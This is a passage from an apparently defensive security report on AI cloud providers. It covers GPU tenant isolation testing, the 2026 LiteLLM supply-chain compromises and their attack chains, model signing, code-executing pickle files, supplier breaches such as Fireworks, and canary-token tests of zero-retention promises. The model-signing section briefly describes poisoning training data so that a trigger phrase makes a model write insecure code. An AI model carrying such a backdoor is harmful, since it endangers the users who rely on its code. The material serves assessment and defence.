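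SemiAnalysis reported its findings to every provider that had supplied a cluster and set a 90-day limit for repairs, which none exceeded. The testers either verified each fix themselves or accepted written confirmation. The exposure that included the intelligence agency was fixed within a week, while the vCluster case took repeated reminders over a few months. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis contacted their customers and investors. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften an earlier finding. SemiAnalysis refused but corrected the month of the test.

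### How much weight the tests can bear

The findings are good evidence that these failures occur at working GPU clouds, but not of how often they occur. Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers with the most serious failures or count how many of the 25 failed each check, so readers can't check whether the "most" in their title is accurate.

The providers weren't a random sample either. Those willing to lend a cluster to a rating firm may be more confident than average, which would make the results look better than those of providers in general. But a cluster that a provider prepares in a hurry for testers may be worse than the ones its customers use.

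SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, and alarming results attract attention to its ratings. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, which launched the ratings, that clients' payments have no connection to them. This statement addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

The vCluster case is better supported because the software's maker confirmed it. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), vCluster accepts the findings and blames the configuration. The provider had used "Shared Nodes", in which tenants have separate control software but run on the same machines. vCluster's documentation recommends this only for groups that trust each other, such as teams within one company. Cloud providers should use "Private Nodes", which gives each tenant its own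 machines, and should separate the tenants' networks.

This defence is reasonable but has one gap. Private Nodes became generally available only in August 2025, and the cluster's software was already at least two years old when SemiAnalysis tested it in 2026, so the provider's version probably didn't include the safer option. That doesn't excuse running it for untrusted customers, but the provider would have needed to upgrade as well as read the current documentation. vCluster also has a commercial interest in the advice, since it sells products for building clouds this way.

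### The ClusterMAX 3.0 ratings

SemiAnalysis published its full ratings on 23 September 2026. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, cover reliability, performance, support and price as well as security. Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*, reports that CoreWeave and Nebius came out as the leaders in a market of about 200 providers. Scott says the review's defining moment was a fault that the testers deliberately caused in a rack of Nvidia chips.

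A hyperscaler looking to rent capacity from a neocloud can use the ratings to shortlist providers. They are less useful for deciding whether to trust a provider with model weights, because good support or quick recovery from hardware faults can raise the overall rating without improving isolation between tenants. Isolation can also differ between one provider's services. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis criticised CoreWeave Classic, an older service, for separating tenants too weakly, but CoreWeave had already recognised the problem and built its own Kubernetes service to replace Classic. The hyperscaler should ask for separate security results for the type of cluster it will rent.

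### What an assessor should ask for

vCluster's reply includes a list of questions for operators of shared GPU clouds. They are a good starting point, and the test results suggest what evidence to request with each answer. The same list works for a provider that is checking its own service and for one that is renting from another.

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Do different tenants ever use the same machine or GPU at the same time? | The placement rules, and records of which tenant used which machine |
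| What stands between tenants after a container escape? | A test that starts with full control of the container's host and tries to go further |
| Which kernel, driver, toolkit and runtime versions are in use? | An automatic report from every machine, compared with the suppliers' latest notices |
| Does an administrator inside a container have special rights on the host? | The settings in use, and a test with a harmless container |
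| Do tenants share Kubernetes control software or the GPU Operator? | A design diagram and a list of each shared service's permissions |
| Can a tenant reach a BMC, a network card's own computer or another tenant's machine? | Network scans from inside a tenant's account, including the InfiniBand network |
| Does the monitoring database itself separate tenants? | A direct query with a tenant's key, bypassing the dashboard |
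| Does cleaning between tenants include the network cards? | Installation records for the cards as well as the server |

A design diagram alone is weak evidence for any of these. The provider with the faulty monitoring system could have accurately diagrammed its separate dashboards, and the InfiniBand provider had correctly created a private group for its tenant. Both mistakes were found only when someone tried to see more than they were supposed to.

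The most convincing evidence about isolation comes from a test between two accounts that the assessor controls. The assessor puts a harmless marker file in one account and tries to read or change it from the other, using only an ordinary customer's access. A failure is almost conclusive, but a pass doesn't prove that the separation is sound, because the next toolkit flaw may break it. A provider renting from a neocloud should get permission for this test in the contract and agree in advance when to stop. SemiAnalysis, for example, stopped testing one InfiniBand network when other customers' machine names appeared.

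## Open-source packages, container images and model files

When a provider updates the gateway that receives tenants' requests, an engineer typically changes one version number. The build system then downloads the new gateway library and every package it needs. Python packages usually come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry to which anyone can upload. A careful provider downloads them through its own mirror of the registry to control which versions its engineers may use. The build system packs the software into a container image and sends it to the production machines. A provider can also skip the build and use a finished image made by someone else, and it can download model files from a hub such as Hugging Face.

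Most of the people who write this software have no contract with the provider, and many packages have no company that could answer a supplier questionnaire. Neely (2026) warns in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that procurement and audit processes built for large suppliers can miss a risk that arrives as a routine update. The provider has to examine the package itself and whatever its maintainers publish about their release process.

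Attackers compromised the gateway library LiteLLM twice in 2026, although it is better placed than most packages. The company behind it sells an enterprise version, so a provider could at least buy a contract.

### The attack of March 2026

The first attack came through Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically. The hacking group TeamPCP had compromised Trivy and used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March the group uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the normal release process and left the source code on GitHub untouched.

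The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, Kubernetes tokens and the SSH keys that staff use to log in to servers. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code could also spread through Kubernetes clusters. FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI.

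The malware was discovered partly by luck. A bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* argues that better-written code would have gone unnoticed.

Accounts differ on how long the bad LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives times almost three hours apart. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the total at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is probably the best. A provider that searched its build records for only the first 40 minutes could have missed most of the exposure. LiteLLM itself advised checking every installation up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload.

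Users downloaded the bad versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI compared this with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and concluded that 40–50% of installations took the newest version. Trend Micro reports 3.4 million downloads in one day, a rate that would put the share closer to a third. Both estimates are rough, but either would mean that anyone able to publish a new version could get it installed by a large share of users.

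Download counts don't show how many organisations were affected, since one build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, possibly including those of AWS and Nvidia. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK reconstructed these numbers and that they still need independent checking.

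The best-known victim is Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples. It isn't clear how Lapsus$ got the data. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, Meta halted its work with Mercor.

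An AI lab that bought training data from Mercor could have had data exposed even if its own systems didn't use the LiteLLM library, because Mercor used it.

### The attack of October 2026

On 30 November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, included a LiteLLM attack in a list of events from "the last few weeks". They gave no date, but they most likely meant the attack of 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's account of it:

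1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company soon removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub account. The token bypassed two-factor login.
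3. With the owner's access, the attacker ran build jobs that leaked other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could approve changes.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. When nobody approved the change, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.
5. The attacker started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. LiteLLM's official pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

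The fifth step normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier that week to speed up releases. Wang points out that the owner's token gave enough access to remove the rule anyway. But an assessor who had checked LiteLLM's release process in September would have recorded a safeguard that was no longer in place by the time of the attack.

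The package was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

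The malware in LiteLLM, a gateway to model services, ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. It stole the gateway's stored keys to those services, and a second component checked every hour for new instructions.

In March, LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the official images were infected too. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images for almost an hour after PyPI had blocked the package. A provider that switched to the official signed image after the March attack could therefore have been infected in October.

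### What each check would have caught

The common checks prove quite different things, and some that would have worked in March would have failed in October.

| Check | What a pass proves | Would it have stopped March? | Would it have stopped October? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The build uses the version someone chose | Yes, if pinned to an earlier version | Yes, on the same condition |
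| Hash | The file is identical to one recorded earlier | Only if recorded from a clean version | Only if recorded from a clean version |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed this file | Only if LiteLLM had already signed its packages | No |
| Build provenance | A certain build system made the file from a stated source | Only if LiteLLM had already published it | Only if it named the malicious repository |
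| Scanning | The scanner found nothing it recognises | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Delayed adoption | Others have had time to find a problem | Yes | Yes |

**Pinning** means recording the exact version of each package so that the build can't pick up a new release automatically. The list must include indirect dependencies, because LiteLLM is often installed as part of another package, such as an AI agent framework. It must also include build tools, since the March attack began with LiteLLM's unpinned copy of Trivy. Container images should be pinned by hash, because the publisher can move a label such as "main-stable" to another image at any time.

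A lock file records a hash for every package, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. This catches a file swapped on the internal mirror. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* explains that hashes alone would not have caught the March litellm attack, because the malicious package was a real upload with a valid hash. An engineer who created a lock file during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one.

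LiteLLM began signing its container images after March. Requiring a valid signature from its release system would have helped that month, because the attacker had PyPI credentials but bypassed the release system. In October the attacker controlled the release system, so the signature was genuine.

**Build provenance.** SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for recording how a build system made a file. The record, called provenance, names the source code, the build system and the instructions it followed. At build level 1 the record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service signs it. At level 3 the service must also prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing the signing key.

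PyPI supports a related kind of signed record, which can show that a release didn't come through a project's usual process. LiteLLM adopted the publishing method that supplies these records only after the March attack, so users had nothing to compare at the time. It is less clear whether a record would have exposed the October attack. One that named only LiteLLM's official release system would have looked normal. If it also named the repository the code came from, a provider could have noticed the switch, but only by comparing that name with the one it expected. Even level 3 would not have blocked the release, because the attacker had accounts authorized to use the build service and didn't need to break into it.

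Comparing the package with its public source would have exposed both attacks. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, treats a mismatch between the two as a risk in itself. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the October source package with LiteLLM's code on GitHub. Five files differed. Four of the differences were harmless and also appeared in earlier, clean releases. The fifth was a single added line that put the malware into the installed package. A reviewer therefore has to understand what each difference does. The comparison would have found nothing if the attacker had put the malware into the public source, which the owner's token allowed.

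**Scanning.** A scanner that looks up known flaws won't catch new malware, because nobody has listed it yet. One that looks for suspicious code is more likely to. The October malware was compressed and encoded, which is unusual in a legitimate package, and Singh's firm published its analysis the same day. But a scanner is also third-party code, and it often runs near valuable credentials. Providers should run it where it can't reach the keys for publishing or deploying software.

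**Delayed adoption** means that the installer or mirror refuses any version until it has been out for a set number of days. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests seven for a company's mirror. Either delay would have stopped both attacks, because the bad versions were gone within hours. Pip, Python's standard installer, gained this feature in version 26.1 (Willison, 2026).

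The delay works only if someone else finds the problem first. In March, the problem was found only because a machine crashed, and malware that stayed inactive for two weeks might outlast the delay. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends pairing it with a scan for known flaws. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default.

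For a gateway, I'd start with the delay and a lock file with hashes, both enforced on the internal mirror so a hurried engineer can't bypass them. Comparing each package with its source takes more work and is probably worth it only for components graded critical.

The provider should also limit what a malicious release can steal. Both versions sent stolen keys to newly created web addresses. The malware would have had trouble delivering them if the gateway's machine had been able to connect only to the services it needed. The provider needs a list of the credentials each machine can reach, since LiteLLM told affected users to replace all of them. A software bill of materials shows where the package is installed, but not which credentials it could reach.

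### What a signed model proves

Model files need their own checks because a model usually consists of several files, and its weights can total hundreds of gigabytes. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a system that the company has used since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue. The system follows an open standard called OpenSSF Model Signing.

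Nvidia lists the hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process, and then signs the list. After downloading the model, the provider computes the hashes again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature against Nvidia's public certificate. The check fails if any file has changed.

Nvidia tells users to download the certificate from the same catalogue as the model. An attacker who controlled the catalogue might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A provider should save the certificate in advance and investigate if it changes. The tool for checking the signature comes from PyPI, and Nvidia sensibly recommends verifying its hash too.

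A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. The catalogue's signed models include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its signature shows that Nvidia published this copy, but it isn't evidence from Meta about how the model was trained.

The signature also doesn't verify the model's behaviour. An attacker could plant examples in the training data that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A publisher unaware of this would sign the finished weights, and every later signature check would pass. The provider can test the model's answers, but a test that never uses the phrase would probably miss the problem.

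### Model files that run code

Loading some model files can run malicious code on the provider's machines. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and one kind of instruction can call almost any Python function. When a malicious file is loaded, its instructions can start a program or read the machine's credentials. Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face that could do harm this way.

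Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the loader has no code to execute. Recent versions of PyTorch also restrict by default what a pickle file can do, though users can turn the restriction off. Neither measure helps if the provider agrees to run Python code that comes with the model, as some models on public hubs require.

A signature doesn't make a pickle file safe, since it only identifies who signed the instructions in it. The provider can refuse pickle files, or convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection. If tenants upload their own models, the provider should load each file inside that tenant's own virtual machine, so that a malicious file can affect only the tenant who uploaded it.

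### What developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied developers' posts on Hugging Face and GitHub to find out which problems they meet more routinely than dramatic incidents such as LiteLLM's. They began with 687,653 models that had at least one download and one "like", and followed links from the models' pages to related GitHub projects. This gave them about 2.2 million discussions and issue reports.

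A search for words such as "vulnerability" found only about 1% of the posts, so the team labelled several hundred posts by hand and trained a small language model to recognise the rest. The model classified 312,868 posts, or 14%, as related to security. They then read a sample of 753 and sorted them into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution.

Incompatible dependencies and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. Incompatible dependencies ranked high partly because Nguyen and colleagues define a security issue as anything, including an accident, that undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. A clash between two packages can therefore count even without an attacker. The 14% figure is also uncertain, because only 18 of the 100 posts used to test the classifier were about security.

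The study also can't show how common hidden attacks are, since developers report only what they notice. Their reports can still be a good early warning. When attackers put cryptocurrency miners into Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, users noticed that something was wrong with the PyPI version and worked out on GitHub what had happened. A provider could watch the issue pages of its critical packages, but should not rely on them. During the March attack on LiteLLM, FutureSearch saw hundreds of bots flood the GitHub discussion with spam, and the discussion was closed from the owner's account, which had probably been compromised.

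Nguyen and colleagues found few concrete solutions to problems with models and data, and those were often indirect. For example, changing the software that loads an unsafe file can make the file harmless, but there may be no equivalent fix for a model that leaks sensitive data. A provider that finds such a fault in a model it did not train may be unable to get a patch, and would then have to restrict what the model can do or replace it.

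## Managed machine-learning platforms and their suppliers

A cloud provider builds a managed ML platform from GPUs, containers and open-source packages, then adds its own services that hold customers' data and act on their behalf. Outside developers often own some of the models on the platform, and another cloud provider may own some of the GPUs.

### What a platform contains

Suppose the retailer with the customer-service assistant wants to train its own version of the model. An engineer tries out code in a notebook, a web page for writing and running code on a rented machine. A training job runs the finished code on many GPUs and saves the new model in a registry. An inference endpoint, a web address backed by GPUs, then runs the model to answer shoppers' questions.

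| Part | What an attacker would want from it | Outside companies it may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Code, and often the engineer's access keys | Makers of the notebook software |
| Training job | Training data and unfinished weights | Package maintainers |
| Model registry | Finished models and container images | Publishers of imported models |
| Inference endpoint | Live questions and answers | Makers of the serving software |
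| Service identities | Permission to act for the customer | Usually none |
| Logs | Records of use, sometimes whole prompts | Monitoring companies |
| Hosted third-party model | Prompts, if the developer runs the model itself | The model's developer |
| Rented outside GPUs | Everything that runs on them | A neocloud and its own suppliers |

A service identity is an account that software uses. The training job needs one to read the retailer's data and save the model. If the platform's default identity can read all of the retailer's storage, so can anyone who can submit a training job. No bill of materials lists these permissions, so the assessor has to open a new customer account and see what the platform grants by default.

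### How AWS, Google Cloud and Azure divide the work

All three companies publish a "shared responsibility" model. AWS takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud and leaves security "in" the cloud to the customer. Google divides responsibility in much the same way, but also promises "shared fate", meaning that it helps with the customer's share through secure defaults and advice. Microsoft has a separate version for AI, with layers for the platform, the application and its use. On a managed platform, each company is responsible for the buildings, hardware and host software, while the customer is responsible for its data, its users' permissions, and any code or container it brings.

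The product documentation is more informative than these general models. The answers below come from the documentation as it stood in 2025, so a provider or customer should recheck them before relying on them.

| Question | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who updates a running notebook machine? | The customer, by stopping and restarting it | The customer, who can schedule automatic upgrades | The customer, by creating a new one |
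| Does the main model service keep prompts by default? | Bedrock: no | Gemini on Vertex AI: cached for up to 24 hours, with some logging to detect abuse | Azure OpenAI: up to 30 days, to detect abuse |
| What limits or reveals access by the provider's staff? | A server design that gives staff no way to log in | A log of staff access to customer content | A customer approval step for some support requests |

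The notebook row is easy to overlook because customers may assume that the provider of a managed service patches everything. A notebook left running for six months can be missing the patches released in that time.

A customer can examine its own permissions and activity logs and test its own endpoint from outside. It can't inspect the host's firmware, the isolation software, the code that serves a hosted model, the provider's internal accounts, or the weights of a closed model. If another company runs the model, the customer usually can't see that company's systems either. For all of these, it depends on evidence from the provider.

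### Assessing suppliers and answering customers

The provider therefore has to assess the companies whose models or GPUs it offers, and then give its own customers evidence about the result.

The provider first needs to establish where a hosted model runs. Some developers hand over the weights and software, and the provider runs them on its own machines. AWS said in 2025 that it did this for Bedrock, copying each developer's software into accounts that the developer couldn't enter. Other providers forward the customer's request to the developer, which then receives the whole prompt.

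Customers may not realise which arrangement they have. Atlas Cloud resells models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news digest by the anoni.net community, Atlas Cloud has told customers who used three of those models on its platform to treat any confidential information they sent as exposed. MiniMax's security monitoring had been collecting web links from forwarded requests.

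The provider should ask a model developer what it records and whether it passes requests on to anyone else. The first question should mention security monitoring, because engineers may not think of a security log as customer data. For a company that supplies GPUs, the provider should apply the isolation tests covered earlier and ask where the company keeps its own development machines and what those machines can reach.

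Providers should give customers evidence specific to each model and service, including which company runs the model, which countries are involved, what each company stores and for how long, and when the last test took place. Audit reports help, but a SOC 2 report may leave out the controls of the provider's suppliers, which a later section covers. If a provider has never asked a supplier for this information, it should tell customers who ask.

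### Flaws that researchers found before 2025

In November 2024, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. The researchers submitted a training job containing their own code and found that the job's service identity could read far more of the project's data than the job needed. They also deployed a malicious model and used the access this gave them to copy other customised models from the same project. Google fixed both flaws. The attack stayed within one customer's project, so the most likely victim was a company whose employee had imported a malicious model from the internet. An assessor can look for excess permissions by comparing those each identity holds with those it has used over a month.

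Hugging Face's Spaces service builds small applications from instructions that users supply. In April 2024, Wiz reported that it had put its own commands into those instructions and reached a container registry shared with other customers. Weak access controls would have let it overwrite their images. Hugging Face fixed the flaw and began using Wiz's product to monitor its cloud settings. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports an intrusion into part of its production systems in July 2026, with no evidence of tampering with public models.

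Microsoft's AI researchers shared training data on GitHub through a link to Azure storage. The token in the link gave access to the whole storage account, with permission to change and delete files. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz reported the problem in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token two days later. GitHub's secret scanning, which Microsoft relies on to catch such mistakes, now also looks for tokens of this type with excessive permissions. An assessor who relied on Azure's records would have missed this token because, as Wiz pointed out, people create such tokens on their own machines and Azure administrators have no list of them.

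### The Fireworks breaches

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks AI runs open models and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The attacker had read settings from customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, and these settings included access keys to other services. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, Fireworks had not explained by mid-November how it lost the credentials.

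The second breach came through a supplier, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Attackers compromised the company on 23 October and used that access the next day to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. Across the two breaches, the attackers obtained billing details and, for a limited set of accounts, keys, datasets and incomplete model weights.

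Fireworks said it found no effect on its inference service, where it keeps no prompts by default. That may well be true, but customers had also given the company other data and keys to their own systems.

| Customer | How the attacker got in | When the customer found out | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The supplier's credentials for storage that Uber had built for it | The supplier told Uber on 9 October | Driver's licence data of 149,346 people |
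| Cursor | A storage key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Cursor's own monitoring detected the activity | Records of coding sessions, then some internal tools |
| Notion | Data that Notion had sent to Fireworks | Fireworks gave warnings on 2 and 6 November | AI chat transcripts, affecting under 1% of workspaces |

The Uber figures come from CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), TechCrunch identified the supplier as Fireworks. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three cases.

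*An update on our recent security incident*, from the coding-tool maker Cursor, describes an attack that began with one supplier's key. Cursor shared session records with Fireworks through a read-only storage bucket, and a small number of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to enter other services that Cursor used and found another credential there. On 29 October the attacker used that credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

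The key was read-only, so an assessor grading it by its formal permissions would probably have called it low risk, even though the contents of the files made it dangerous.

An assessor could have found earlier that Fireworks kept research machines at another cloud company, and asked whether those machines could reach customer data, but could hardly have predicted the theft of Fireworks' credentials. Checks on the customers' side would have been more useful. Cursor could have searched the bucket for passwords before sharing it, and deleted the older records, most of which dated from 2025. Where possible, it has since restricted its suppliers' credentials so that they work only from expected network locations. Uber's security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid. A provider can test for that weakness by using a supplier's key from an unexpected place and checking whether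 anyone notices.

Fireworks attributes the attacks to a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. The attribution is the company's own, but the motive is plausible. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. An inference company is an attractive target for such a group even if none of its customers has interesting data.

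### Brev and Lightning AI

Brev is Nvidia's service for developers who want a GPU machine without setting one up themselves. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity from 4 to 20 October 2026. The intruder may have obtained the SSH keys that Brev used to connect to customers' machines. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Tom's Hardware covered Nvidia's notice to customers on 2 November, 13 days after the activity ended.

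Whatever the entry point was, an assessor could have asked beforehand whether Brev kept permanent keys to its customers' machines. A platform can instead issue keys that expire after about an hour, which leaves a thief much less to steal. Customers also shouldn't rely entirely on Nvidia's finding of no misuse, because a login with a stolen key looks like an ordinary login, and the best record of it may be on the customer's own machine.

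Nanos and colleagues list Lightning AI, which sells a platform for building and training models, among the companies breached in the weeks before 30 November. They give no details of how the attackers got in, how the breach affected customers or when the company gave notice of it. A provider that uses Lightning AI should ask the company for those details and, in the meantime, replace any keys it has stored there.

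### Testing a promise not to keep data

Zero data retention normally means that a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. This is a stronger promise than a promise not to train on the data, since a company can keep prompts for years without training on them. It doesn't cover theft during processing.

The best public test so far comes from Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web link and fake AWS keys, known as canary tokens. The keys belonged to an empty account, so any attempt to use one showed that someone had read that prompt.

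The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the results:

- Attackers had broken into three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, they took every test request sent during a few short periods in late October. Some were requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic near the entrance.
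- Sellers on an inference marketplace offered the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected customers' prompts.
- A Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. US hosting companies that resold the lab's models also triggered its link-fetching program.

An attacker who copies requests as they arrive can steal prompts even from a provider that deletes everything on time, so these results don't all prove that a provider broke its promise. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

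A quick visit to a link is also ambiguous, because an automatic security scanner may have made it. MiniMax gave this explanation on 24 November, saying that its monitoring had recorded links from some forwarded requests, including some marked for zero retention, and had opened some of the links. It said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders. Even by this account, its security logs kept part of what customers had typed.

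A long delay is better evidence of storage. In one case, someone posted a test link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Dragos had revealed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted all of it must have had a stored copy.

In response to the research, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. It announced the changes on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). An endpoint is one provider's version of one model, so a provider with 20 models can account for 20 endpoints. The 125 endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged and to others that OpenRouter removed from the list as a precaution, so they don't represent 125 proven violations.

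By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it dropped, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the English version of the anoni.net digest. Endpoints must pass validation before they return to the list, and OpenRouter is adapting the Dragos test for repeated use. A cloud provider could apply the same checks to every company that runs models for it.

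The sampling formula used earlier for hardware can roughly estimate how many planted keys this test needs. If an intruder copies every request but tries only 1% of the keys at random, 299 planted keys give a 95% chance that at least one triggers an alert. If none does, that is still weak evidence that a company deleted the prompts, since it could store every prompt without anyone trying the keys.

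Attestation could in principle offer a more direct check. The provider would publish its serving code, outsiders would confirm that the code doesn't save prompts, and the machine would prove that it runs that code. But this covers only the machines that take part, so a gateway in front of them could still keep a copy of the prompts. The largest breach Dragos found was close to the entry point.

### What to put in the contract

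Technical checks leave many questions unanswered, so the provider also needs contract terms with its suppliers. Customers will want matching terms from the provider. Where prompts contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already sets minimum requirements for these terms.

**Subprocessors** are companies that a supplier uses to handle its customers' personal data. Under the GDPR, a supplier needs the customer's permission to use them. If that permission is general, the supplier must announce changes so that the customer can object. The supplier remains liable for what its subprocessors do. In 2025, AWS and Google promised at least 30 days' notice of a new subprocessor in their standard terms. A customer who objects may have no remedy except to leave, and 30 days is a short time in which to move a production model.

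The list can also be incomplete. A supplier might leave out the company that hosts its research machines if it believes those machines hold no customer data. The contract should therefore require the supplier to name every company whose systems could reach the data, even if they are not meant to.

The GDPR requires a supplier to report a personal data breach "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. Many contracts add one. According to David's timeline, Fireworks noticed the misuse of the stolen credentials on 6 October, the attacker used them on Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber heard about the misuse on 9 October. A supplier could have met a 72-hour deadline and still warned Uber too late. The contract should require an immediate warning about any credential that might be compromised, even before the supplier knows whether anyone has used it.

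The first notice may also be wrong. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that Fireworks first reported a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and it confirmed the final dataset two days after that. Notion had disconnected Fireworks by the morning after the first warning, which was the right decision given what it knew. A provider should get the right to updates at fixed intervals and to the affected data, so it can do its own analysis.

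**Audit rights.** The GDPR gives customers a right to audits, including inspections, but large suppliers usually offer an audit report instead. A neocloud with a few big customers may agree to more. With such a supplier, permission to send canary tokens and run the two-account isolation test described earlier is probably worth more than an office visit. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to secure inspection rights over suppliers of critical technology services. A cloud provider that serves these firms will need similar rights over its own suppliers.

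The contract should specify how quickly the supplier must return and delete data when the customer leaves, including copies in logs and backups, and in what format it must hand over a customised model. Notion and Cursor could stop using Fireworks quickly. Notion had been using it to run open models, which other companies can also run. A customer whose only copy of a trained model was in the supplier's registry would have had a harder choice. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service dataset downloads during its response. A customer that waits for a breach before making its own copy may therefore find the download disabled.

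## Dependence on few suppliers, and government restrictions

Notion could quickly replace Fireworks because other companies run the same open models. A cloud provider replacing its GPU vendor would need different chips, different software and tenants willing to use both, and the new chips would probably come from the same factory. A government may also cut the provider off from a supplier by forbidding the purchase.

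### How concentrated the supply is

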